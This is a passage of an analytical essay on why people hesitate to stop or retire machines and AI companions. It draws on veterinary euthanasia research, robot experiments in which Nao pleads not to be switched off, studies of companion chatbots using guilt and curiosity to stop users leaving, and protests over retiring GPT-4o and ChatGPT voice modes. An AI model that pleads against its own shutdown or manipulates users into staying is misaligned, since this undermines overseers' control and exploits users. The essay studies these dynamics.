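Some owners end treatment too soon. MPR News' *Survey finds widespread 'moral distress' among veterinarians* (2018) quotes Virginia Sinnott-Stutzman, an emergency vet in Boston, who sees some owners choose euthanasia because they can't or won't pay for treatment, and others insist on continuing when there is no hope. One of the two vets Kiss and colleagues interviewed had refused requests for euthanasia that he thought unjustified, and had sometimes taken over ownership of an animal to keep it alive.

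A weak bond makes owners more likely to choose euthanasia too early. A few of the New Zealand owners had a casual relationship with their cat or were less close to it than to earlier cats, and some chose euthanasia earlier than they otherwise might have, for their own benefit. *From bond to guardianship* presents the bond as protection against owners giving up their pets. A clinic that made its clients less attached might therefore see fewer pets kept alive too long but more euthanized too early.

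One New Zealand owner thought euthanasia was "better a week too early than a day too late". Vets have a similar saying, which Allen (2024) phrases as a question in *Euthanasia*. Whether this is good advice depends on what the animal would lose. If Tilly had died a week earlier in September, she would have lost some poor days and avoided worse ones. Under the same rule, a young dog with a treatable illness and an owner short of money could lose years of life.

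Owners cannot easily tell from their feelings afterwards whether they decided too early, too late or at the right time. Vonk and colleagues found that people with more empathy felt guiltier both about deciding too early and about deciding too late. Researchers at Texas A&M compared owners whose dogs had been put to sleep with owners whose dogs had died unassisted, and found similar rates of grief, guilt and blame in both groups. Ruth's guilt in October is therefore poor evidence that she waited too long.

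### How the pattern could carry over to a long-lived agent

None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to it is an inference. A long-lived agent is an AI system that keeps its memory and its role with the same people over months or years. Suppose one has handled an office's accounts for two years and begins to invent details in its reports. The staff rewrite its instructions. A month later the problem returns, and they add a check on its output. When it recurs, they clear part of the agent's memory. Each repair takes an afternoon, while replacing the agent would take months, so each repair seems sensible. As with Ruth and the next dose, the staff never compare the whole series of repairs with stopping.

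When repairs have repeatedly failed, the next one is less likely to work. Suppose that 80% of faults are shallow and the rest are deep, and that a repair fixes a shallow fault 90% of the time but a deep one only 10% of the time.

| Failed repairs so far | Chance that the fault is shallow | Chance that the next repair works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 74% |
| One | 31% | 35% |
| Two | 5% | 14% |

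A team that treats each return of the problem as a new fault will keep believing that the next repair has a 74% chance of working. After two failures, the chance is actually 14%. People who are fond of the agent have an extra reason to treat each failure as isolated, much as an owner may see an animal's bad day that way because it ate well the day before.

The comparison has limits because engineers can sometimes find the cause of a fault and remove it completely, which vets can rarely do for an old cat. A long history of repairs is therefore not in itself a reason to retire a system. Whether the same fault keeps returning matters more. Replacing a system may also introduce new faults that nobody yet knows how to handle.

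Office staff and the agent's developer could also stay silent with each other, as Ruth and her vet did. The staff may take the developer's continued repairs as a sign that the agent is sound, while the developer takes their continued use of it as a sign that they are content. Tilly's illness would have forced a decision within months even if nobody had spoken, but an agent that works well enough between faults may never force one. The staff could go on having it repaired for years without anyone asking whether they should stop.

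## What people do when a machine asks not to be switched off

A system may plead with someone who has already decided to switch it off. Several laboratories have staged this situation with robots and found that a few words of protest can sway people who have only just met the machine.

### A plea from a robot people had just met

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week with Nao, then played a game in which it asked questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about its own tastes with some participants, while with others it just recorded each answer and moved on. An experimenter in another room secretly chose what the robot said.

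The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of them, Nao was scripted to cry out "No! Please do not switch me off!" and say it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 for whom Nao stayed silent. Of these 14, eight said they felt sorry for the robot and six said they did not want to act against its will.

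Friendly talk did not significantly change whether people switched Nao off, and it did not make the plea more effective. People liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stressed afterwards, but there was no sign that liking it made them hesitate.

People hesitated longest when a machinelike Nao robot suddenly begged to stay on, taking 14.4 seconds on average to reach for the button. They took 6.2 seconds when a friendly Nao begged, and four or five when the robot didn't beg. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst clashed with the impression people had already formed of the machinelike robot. Times in the slowest group varied so widely that a few very slow people could account for much of the gap.

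The researchers varied the plea and the friendliness independently, so they could measure each effect separately. The plea worked on people who had no relationship with the machine, so its effect is not attachment bias. It looks more like caregiving, so keeping attached colleagues out of the decision would not prevent it.

The experiment provides much less evidence about bonds, because people are unlikely to form one during ten minutes of jokes. It was also small, with only 43 people hearing the plea. It would have needed about 160 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who left the robot on.

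### When someone has given an order

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, made switching off sound more serious by telling participants that it would erase the robot's memory and personality for ever. The participants, mostly from Eindhoven University of Technology, spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a talking robot with a cat's face. iCat made either clever or poor suggestions, and either asked politely to make them or insisted on taking its turn. When the experimenter told participants by walkie-talkie to switch it off, iCat begged every one of them not to. Its speech slowed down as they turned the dial to switch it off.

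All 38 people in the analysis switched off the iCat robot. They took 34.5 seconds on average when it had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. When it had shown only one of these qualities, the averages were 15 and 18 seconds. In a 2013 radio report on KAZU, Bartneck recalled people telling the robot that they were sorry but it had to be done, "But then they still wouldn't do it." The game was over by then, so iCat's cleverness gave them no practical reason to wait.

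Each group had only eight or eleven people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. The results also conflict with the later study, in which people hesitated for less time when a friendly robot begged than when a machinelike one did. It remains unclear whether a pleasant manner makes a machine harder to switch off.

Bartneck later told Popular Science (*Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*) that people hesitate particularly when the robot would lose its memory or personality. His experiment could not test this, because every participant expected the robot to lose both. If he is right, keeping a model's weights and memory would make it easier for people to shut the model down.

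*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) tested whether people would grant a robot's plea that went against a human's order. The 106 participants, students in Hungary, guided the robot Nao across a grid of tiles as its supervisor, worked through the task with it as an equal, or only described a route to it. They had clear instructions to switch it off at the end. As they were about to, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

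*Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, Őrsi's thesis on the psychology of human–robot interaction, reports that a third of participants (35) did not switch the robot off when it pleaded with them not to. Their roles made no significant difference to whether they switched it off, though supervisors who rejected the plea did so faster. Even the quickest group hesitated for eight seconds on average.

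The 35 include people who told the experimenter, who sat behind a partition, that they did not know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it. According to the paper's procedure, participants then turned the robot off. If so, the result largely agrees with Bartneck's, in that people hesitated when told to switch the robot off but eventually complied.

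The lasting refusals in the 2018 experiment may therefore be partly due to its wording, which made switching off optional. None of these experiments compared an order with an option, so this is inferred from studies in different laboratories, with different robots and procedures. If it holds, a plea is most likely to succeed when the overseer is free to choose and has nobody nearby to reassure them.

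People's general attitudes also mattered. Őrsi and colleagues found that students with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave Nao on. They also describe a 2019 study by Nicolas Spatola in which people who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. In the 2018 experiment, people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots took about the same time to switch Nao off whether or not it begged.

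Students who felt tense about Nao's request were also more likely to leave it on, but that finding is partly circular. They filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and two of its four items on tension were about being unsure whether to switch Nao off and being torn between the robot and the experimenter. Someone who had just hesitated or refused would naturally agree with both. Nao pleaded with every student, so the study cannot show how many would have hesitated or refused without a plea.

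### Power-down as death or sleep

People can see a machine's shutdown as a death even if the machine never speaks. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 undergraduates sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm moved as if it were watching them. The researchers then asked each student to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as robots' motors usually do, and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

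Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse in an abrupt shutdown, 17 used words such as "dying" or "lifeless". Of the 20 who saw it shut down gradually, 17 described the shutdown neutrally, often as going to sleep. Students in the first group often suggested that the arm should lower or fold itself slowly, although none of them had seen the gradual version.

Designers could spare people some distress by copying the gradual movement, but students who saw it also rated the arm as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive. A machine that folds up gently might be easier to switch off the first time but harder the next, because it seems more like a creature. It might equally get easier each time if people think of the machine as sleeping. Oberlender and Erel asked about impressions after a single shutdown, and they recommend studying repeated ones.

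A sleeplike ending suits an overnight pause or a model whose weights the company will keep. It would mislead users about a permanent deletion and could encourage them to wait for a companion that is not coming back. Knox and colleagues point to another kind of ending in Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s. Some died if children neglected them, which upset the children, but some that grew up well found a partner and left. A companion app could write a similar departure into its story, although nobody seems to have tested whether this would make users more willing to let a companion go.

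### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Users of companion apps face a much smaller version of this choice whenever they end a chat. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, using a language model to play the user. After four exchanges, the model sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers classified 200 replies from each app.

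On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to farewells were manipulative. They made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted out physically holding the user back. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no such replies to 200 farewells, so a company can build a language-model companion that doesn't send them.

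The researchers then measured how well these replies work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 |
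| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

The paper's headline claim that these replies raise engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people for only about six times as long as a neutral goodbye.

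The reply most like Nao's plea had the smallest effect, though it still kept people more than twice as long as the neutral one. Guilt explained none of the extra time or messages. De Freitas and colleagues had thought this likely in a single short chat, because people usually feel guilt towards someone they are close to. The hint of something more to say worked so well because it made people curious. Anger led people to send more messages, but not to stay longer. In 250 of the chats that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One participant answered the needy version with "you're going to stop existing lol".

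Pleading may even backfire. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 70 out of 100 after the needy reply and 46 after a neutral one. It was 43 after the hint, about the same as after the neutral reply, so a company could use hints to hold people's attention without making them more likely to quit.

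In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. As with Nao, the tactic worked without a bond. But the chats differed by only ten minutes, and the researchers tested only the hint, which relies on curiosity. De Freitas later predicted that guilt appeals work better on more attached users, but this has not been tested.

People can reopen a chat a minute after closing it, so these experiments measure how long they linger, not whether they would refuse to shut a system down. Research on other kinds of sympathy for chatbots doesn't test that decision either. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), for example, participants said a chatbot's displays of emotion made them want to comfort it, but they did not have to decide whether to delete it.

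In the autumn of 2026 many people pretended to ChatGPT that they were about to delete its app, then posted its reply. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) reports that a single repost drew more than 14 million views. In one widely shared reply, ChatGPT went over months of chats about a pregnancy, a newborn's sleep and trouble at work. It told the user to go and enjoy "that sweet baby and real life", and said it would be waiting if she ever downloaded it again.

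That reply reminded her of what they had talked about but did not ask her to stay. The reminder alone might make deletion feel like a loss, and a robot she had known for ten minutes could not have given her one. One creator captioned her video "How could I ever delete this app????", but she later described it as a TikTok trend. The posts show which replies people enjoyed sharing, but not how many users meant to delete the app or changed their minds.

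### An experiment with a bond and a real danger

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people decide whether to delete or permanently stop a language-model agent. The robot experiments come closest, but participants spent only a few minutes with the robot, and most were students who knew that researchers were observing them.

Leaving the robot on also did no harm, so the expected harm in the threshold model was zero, and even a slight reluctance to stop the robot (a small A) could tip someone towards leaving it on. The 13 people who spared Nao when they had a free choice show that a plea can make people reluctant, but not how reluctant. Everyone in Bartneck's experiment switched the robot off, so by the end nobody's reluctance outweighed the awkwardness of disobeying an experimenter. We can't tell from either result what people would do if leaving the machine on put somebody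 at risk.

A better experiment would create the bond first. Researchers could randomly assign people to use either a relationship-seeking agent or an equally flattering neutral one for several months. They would then show participants evidence that the agent had a fault that could hurt someone else, and let them decide whether to stop it. Half of the agents in each group would object to being stopped. Stopping an agent would really end it, and leaving it on would carry a real risk.

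Using money as the stakes would make the risk measurable and keep it within ethical limits. Suppose that leaving the agent on might cost another participant $20, and stopping it costs its user $2. A user who gives both people's money equal weight, and has no other reason to keep the agent, should stop it once the chance of harm reaches 10%. If users of the neutral agent wait until 20%, they are acting as if stopping it cost them an extra $2. If users of the relationship-seeking agent wait until 35%, they are acting as if it cost them an extra $5. The bond would then account for about $3 of the extra amount, and the researchers could also measure how much a plea added in each group.

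Some of that $3 would be a legitimate loss. To estimate how much, researchers could ask other participants, equally attached to their own agents, to make the same decision about a stranger's agent. If these participants stopped it at 25%, they would be valuing the stranger's loss at $3 beyond the $2 payment. The remaining $2 of the owners' $5 would be a reasonable estimate of the owners' partiality towards their own agents.

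A few months would still be short compared with the years some people spend with a companion. Researchers could hardly delete a companion someone had kept for years, but they could recruit long-term users and, with their consent, offer them a real choice about suspending it for a month. These users would have chosen their companions themselves, so differences between them and newer users could come from personality or loneliness as well as the bond. Researchers could still randomly vary whether the companion objected, said nothing or agreed to the suspension, and test whether a plea has more effect after years together than it did after ten minutes with Nao.

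## How attached users change a company's decision

An attached user's grief affects a company's decision only if the people responsible learn of it and it gives them a reason to change their minds. Since 2023, companies have reversed decisions at least three times after attached users protested, but they have sometimes gone ahead despite protests.

| Planned change | Company's main reason | What the company did |
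|---|---|---|
| Replika: remove erotic roleplay (February 2023) | A regulator's concerns about minors | Restored it for existing users in March 2023 |
| Soulmate: close the app (September 2023) | No known safety reason | Closed it |
| GPT-4o: replace it with GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5 was newer and more capable | Restored it to paying users within days |
| ChatGPT's Standard Voice: end it (September 2025) | A newer voice mode was faster and more expressive | Kept it |
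| GPT-4o: retire it from ChatGPT (February 2026) | Few people still chose it, and newer models had improved | Retired it |
| Standard Voice: end it (December 2026) | A newer voice mode was faster, and nearly everyone used it | Had not changed its plan by 7 December |

### Replika and Soulmate

Replika users complained when Luka, the company behind the app, removed erotic roleplay. Luka was still running the app and still had the earlier version, and many of the people complaining were paying subscribers. In late March 2023, it let users switch back to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

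*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues of how Replika users understood the change. To them it was like their companion's death, and they felt betrayed. They came to see the removal more as a wrong the company had done them than as a product update they disliked. A company can offer sympathy for grief and change nothing, but it has more trouble ignoring customers who accuse it of wronging them, because other customers may believe the accusation.

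Soulmate's users had much less leverage. The app closed at the end of September 2023, and threatening to cancel a subscription puts no pressure on a company that is already ending the service. Jaime Banks studied users' reactions to the closure in *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). As Lai describes the findings, how users coped depended on what they believed the companion was. Those who thought it could move to another service might try to "reincarnate" its persona there, while those who thought it was tied to the app mourned it as dead.

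Both groups grieved, so grief alone does not explain why only Replika's users got their companions back. Luka could undo its change fairly easily and risked losing subscribers if it refused.

### How private grief becomes a shared complaint

Many attached users first meet others like themselves in an online forum. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI from its start in December 2024 to August 2025. The Reddit community had more than 27,000 members. Pictures of couples were the largest group of posts, at about 20%, and about 17% of posts dealt with model updates and loss. Most of the posts had nothing to do with protest.

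ChatGPT came up as a partner in 36.7% of the posts and Replika in only 1.6%, though Replika's users have their own forums. More posts described a relationship that had grown by accident out of ordinary use (10.2%) than one the user had sought (6.5%). A company that never meant to sell companions may therefore have many attached users, and may learn how many only when it withdraws a model.

Members share ways of preserving a companion through an update, such as saving its "voice DNA", the companion's own description of its style, for the next model's instructions. They also defend each other against ridicule. The moderators ban debate about whether AI is conscious because it distracts from the relationships themselves. Someone ashamed of mourning a chatbot can find others there mourning the same one, on the same day and because of the same company. This probably makes it easier to turn a private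 loss into a public complaint, though Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not track whether individual members did so.

An overseer who relied on this forum to judge a model would get a favourable picture. A quarter of the posts described a clear overall benefit to the user's life, and 3% described an overall harm. But the sample contains only the highest-ranked posts, and members are unlikely to vote for a post that condemns their AI partners. Also, a language model classified the posts, and a different model given the same task agreed with it only moderately.

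Users who grieve over a voice can also take their complaints to the company. A user on OpenAI's forum who disliked the newer voice mode started a thread called *Advanced voice versus standard voice*, emailed it to the company's support address, and then urged others to write too "so we can be heard".

### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost at once. Some people had lost a way of working, and others felt a personal loss. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back.

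Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. But he described the mistake as suddenly withdrawing models that people "depended on in their workflows". Companies can acknowledge practical dependence more easily than love, so it probably helped the protesters that users who relied on the models for work complained at the same time as users who loved them.

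Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on the social network X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and found relational attachment, such as calling the model a friend, in about 27% of them, and practical dependence, such as relying on it for creative work, in about 13%. About 6% expressed both. Nearly three-fifths of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

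Lai then used lists of phrases to find posts that complained of losing a choice and posts that demanded rights, such as a say in which models OpenAI kept. Of the posts that complained of losing a choice, 27.7% also demanded rights, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. Talk of grief and friendship was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice turned separate grievances into a collective protest. If so, letting users keep an old model for a while might reduce the protest, even if it did little to ease their grief.

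The evidence for this is thin. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, an average of almost four each. Everyone in the sample had used the campaign's hashtag, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate. Lai used separate lists of phrases to measure lost choice and rights, but the two measures are close in meaning, because complaining that a company forced a change on you is close to claiming a right. The most striking figure, that about half of the posts with words like "forced" demanded rights, is based on 31 posts. Because the posts were written during the same few days, they cannot show whether the loss of choice led people to demand rights or whether campaigners picked up both kinds of language from one another. Lai acknowledges most of these limits and treats the results as associations.

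The study explains more persuasively why users protested instead of leaving. It uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (trying to change it from within). Many protesters believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of them wrote. Users who believe this see no way to rebuild their companion elsewhere, as Soulmate users tried to do, so their only option is to persuade OpenAI to bring it back.

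### Why the February retirement held

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested, as they had in August 2025, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice in August but gave users 15 days' notice before removing it again in February. By then, users had also had six months with the restored model to switch. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Subscribers who wanted GPT-4o only for such work had probably moved by February, leaving the campaign with fewer of the users whose complaints Altman had found easiest to accept.

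OpenAI had also changed what it offered in place of GPT-4o. It said feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. These changes would satisfy someone who missed a warm manner, but would do less for someone who missed Rui in particular.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Campaigners called this figure misleading, and they were partly right, because most users had the free version of ChatGPT, which did not offer GPT-4o. The campaigners put ChatGPT's total at about 800 million users, so 0.1% would be 800,000 people. If one user in twenty paid, those 800,000 would be 2% of the people who could have chosen the model. That is still a small share, and it suggests that little money was at stake. If all 800,000 paid $20 a month and all cancelled,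 OpenAI would lose about $190 million a year.

A count of users also doesn't measure how much each of them would lose. In the threshold model, the legitimate loss L depends on both the number of users affected and how much each one loses. A company that correctly predicts that hardly anyone would notice a retirement could still underestimate L if the few who noticed were badly hurt.

By January, OpenAI also faced lawsuits over GPT-4o. In late August 2025, about two weeks after the model's return, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had validated his suicidal thoughts. In November, seven more lawsuits in California alleged that the model had contributed to suicides and delusions. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. Its January announcement does not mention the lawsuits, but keeping the model in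 service could have exposed the company to more claims, which would have been a legal reason to retire it.

The lawsuits may also have changed how OpenAI interpreted its users' grief. In August 2025, messages from people who could not bear to lose GPT-4o gave the company a reason to restore it. In early February 2026, a week before OpenAI retired the model, Altman said on a podcast that relationships between people and AI were something to worry about more. A company with that worry could read the same messages as evidence that the model was doing harm.

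Any of these changes could explain why the February decision held. They all happened between the same two events, so comparing the events cannot show which changes mattered, or whether OpenAI had simply learned that such protests fade. Notice may have helped. Anthropic gave two months' warning before it shut off three older Claude models in the summer of 2025. Platformer reports that some 200 people attended a funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco, but no comparable revolt followed. However, Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so a quieter reaction was likely anyway.

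OpenAI also ended the service in stages. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April. This gave them seven more weeks than individual users. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

### The protesters' case

Three days before GPT-4o's retirement, #keep4o campaigners published the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Its tone is angry, and several of its arguments would need an answer even if nobody had been attached to the model.

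One argument the campaigners make is about disability. They describe GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" that helps neurodivergent people deal with a world that is often inaccessible to them. They surveyed 604 users and report that none of those who relied on the model for accessibility said GPT-5.2 met their needs. In that same group, 47% said their therapist viewed their use of GPT-4o positively, and none said their therapist viewed it negatively.

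Campaigners ran this survey among people likely to support them, and the therapists' opinions are second-hand, so it cannot show how many disabled users would be worse off. But a company can hardly learn about such needs unless disabled users describe them. OpenAI could have tested the claim by watching some of these users try the same tasks with the newer model. If they failed, the loss would belong in L whether or not they also loved GPT-4o.

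Other users objected because the changes disrupted their work. Lai quotes one who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". In a post titled *Concern* on OpenAI's developer forum, a subscriber facing the loss of Standard Voice in 2025 explained that the replacement could not run the custom actions in the tools they had built, and that the only workarounds were awkward or expensive. These are ordinary complaints about a supplier, and a good transition plan could address many of them.

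The campaigners also say that OpenAI kept people paying by giving assurances it later abandoned. According to the #keep4o movement, Altman promised plenty of notice before any future retirement, and said in a livestream on 29 October 2025 that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. Fifteen days is hardly plenty of notice for someone who has used a model daily for more than a year. They also allege that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive and safe. If it did, the company was using people's trust in GPT-4o to get them to accept the model's retirement.

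Finally, the campaigners object to being described as ill, including through the words "addiction" and "delusion" and the phrase "AI psychosis". They point out that OpenAI had encouraged people to see GPT-4o as a companion. When it launched the model in May 2024, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. In their press release, the campaigners also complain that OpenAI staff mocked them. They say one employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the model's retirement.

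A user in distress can still be right that 15 days is too short or that a newer model does not work for her. Some GPT-4o users were unwell, and the lawsuits allege that the model made some people worse, but an overseer who treats all grief as a symptom will miss the practical complaints that came with it.

The release somewhat weakens its case by citing Lai's study as proof that losing GPT-4o causes a "neurological" bereavement and that the protest was mathematically predictable. Lai studied posts on a social network, took no brain measurements, and warns that the figures do not establish causes.

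### Standard Voice

Standard Voice is ChatGPT's original voice mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, one model turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and a third model reads it aloud. OpenAI says that passing the conversation between models loses information and makes the replies slow and stilted.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* reported that OpenAI planned to end the mode on 9 September 2025 in favour of a faster, more expressive one, then called Advanced Voice. Users had about a month's notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* quotes one user who was "devastated" at the prospect of losing the voice Cove after more than a year. Others said the newer mode gave generic answers in a flat tone. OpenAI relented and kept Standard Voice.

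The organisers of the petition *Keep ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Original Voices Permanent* told supporters that OpenAI had paused the removal only because of their petitions and posts, and that they now needed a permanent commitment from the company. They may have overestimated their influence, but when a company pauses a planned removal, people learn that such decisions are negotiable.

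On 10 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Standard and Advanced Voice on 11 December, leaving GPT-Live, a newer mode that can listen and speak at the same time. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that OpenAI said nearly everyone who used voice in ChatGPT was already using GPT-Live. Advanced Voice will remain available for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them.

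TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes the users who reacted as a small but vocal part of the community. SEXTECHGUIDE's *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026) reported on 7 December that several petitions had gathered thousands of signatures. Their supporters complain that GPT-Live cannot read earlier messages and remembers little. They find Standard Voice's answers deeper, probably because a full text model writes them. One signer said that Cove sounded like his late brother and that its removal would feel like "losing him again". OpenAI had not replied to SEXTECHGUIDE's question about whether it might cancel the retirement, which was still planned as of 7 December, four days before the deadline.

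This history weakens the idea that giving users notice is enough to keep a company from backing down on a retirement. OpenAI gave about a month's notice in 2025 and backed down. It gave about a month again in 2026 and had not backed down by 7 December. GPT-4o's users got only about two weeks in February 2026, and OpenAI did not back down then either. Low use fits the pattern better, since OpenAI cited it for both 2026 decisions but neither of the 2025 ones.

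But how many people use a system depends partly on the company. People mostly take the default, and OpenAI chooses the default. A company that wants to retire a popular system can make the replacement the default, wait a year and then report that hardly anyone uses the old one. This may be a considerate way to manage a transition, because it lets most people leave at their own pace. It also means that low use is not independent evidence that the replacement is as good.

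The campaign to save Standard Voice has also become more careful about what it says. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) was started by a business owner who founded a Reddit community of more than 1,100 members to defend the feature. It asks supporters not to focus on ChatGPT as a spouse or only companion, or on being unable to cope without a certain voice, and not to use threats of self-harm to persuade OpenAI. It warns that such messages could turn a discussion about a product into one about safety. Instead, it asks supporters to write about work, accessibility and whether they would cancel. It also asks those who choose AI systems for an employer to mention that, which could put company contracts at risk as well as members' own subscriptions.

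Advice like this makes attachment harder for an overseer to see, although none of it is dishonest. The petition asks people to be truthful about cancelling, and many supporters do use the feature for work. But if someone repeated Lai's count on messages written under these guidelines, the share showing relational attachment would fall well below 27%, even if the writers felt exactly as the GPT-4o protesters had. An overseer therefore cannot estimate how attached users are from the reasons they give in public. The arguments about work and accessibility still have to be judged on their merits, since a user's attachment does not make her account of her workflow false.

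### Whether safety was at stake

Attached users can change what a company does. The empathic shutdown problem also concerns whether they can make a company keep something it believes is dangerous, and most of these cases don't test that well. OpenAI wanted to end Standard Voice because it was slow and had a successor. Soulmate's users did not get the company to reverse its decision.

Replika comes closest, because the change followed a regulator's concerns about children. Luka restored the feature for only some users, chosen by the date they had joined, which does not show their age. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million and found that the app's age checks were still deficient. Pressure from users did not cause those deficiencies, but it helped bring the feature back before the company had fixed them.

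The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 is harder to classify. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a better and less sycophantic model, but had not said it was withdrawing GPT-4o to protect anyone. The protest therefore did not reverse a declared safety measure, but it did bring GPT-4o back for another six months, even though it flattered people more than its replacement did. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the harm or good GPT-4o did in that time.

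OpenAI did not give safety as its reason in February 2026 either, and it kept offering GPT-4o to businesses and developers, which it probably would not have done if it thought the model too dangerous to run. Some of its staff did have safety concerns. The campaigners quote an OpenAI researcher who in November 2025 had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. If such concerns contributed to the decision, leaving them out of the announcement spared the company an argument about safety, but it also left users disputing usage figures instead of the real question, whether the model hurt people.

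The safety measure that users challenged most directly was a correction to GPT-4o. In September 2025 OpenAI began passing some GPT-4o conversations to a different model without telling users. "#keep4o movement" reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described this as a way to strengthen safeguards. The campaigners say that almost any personal talk triggered the switch, not only signs of distress, and that 79% of the disabled users in their survey found ChatGPT harder or impossible to use as a result. They want a "Safety Waiver" that would exempt them from the switching.

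By their account, Altman conceded in October that the restrictions had gone too far and promised to relax them in December, but that never happened. The pressure led to a promise, but it is unclear whether it weakened the safeguard. The complaint may also have been partly right. If a safeguard interrupts many people who are in no danger, it should be targeted more precisely, and OpenAI could check whether this was happening by reviewing a sample of the conversations it had redirected. A waiver would be a worse remedy, because the people most eager to sign one might include some of those the safeguard was meant to protect.

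The campaigners also asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's text-only weights if it no longer wanted to run the model. Publishing them would have let disabled users keep a tool they relied on, but it would also have let anyone copy the model, after which neither OpenAI nor a regulator could have corrected it or taken it out of use. Of all the campaign's demands, this one would have reduced overseers' control the most, and it was the only one they could never have reversed.

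OpenAI's experience may be a poor guide to an emergency. The February retirement followed months of preparation, and by then a replacement was in place and few people still used the old model. An overseer who discovers a serious danger in a popular system would have to act in conditions more like those of August 2025, without notice and while millions of people were using the system. Platformer thinks users should normally get several months' warning, but it makes an exception for the risk of catastrophic harm. Users might accept a sudden shutdown if the company explained the danger. Replika's users protested even though the concern was for children, but most of them were presumably adults who did not think they were at risk. None of these companies told its users that the system they loved was dangerous to them or to other people, so nobody knows how many would still have asked for it back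 if it had.

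## Attachment among people who build and work with AI

Some of an AI company's staff can decide to keep a model, whereas users who love it can only ask the company to. An engineer may be fond of the model, proud of having built it, and paid in shares whose value depends on it. Any of these could lead her to argue against stopping it, but the alternatives she would accept would depend on which one was her reason.

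### Affection, pride and money

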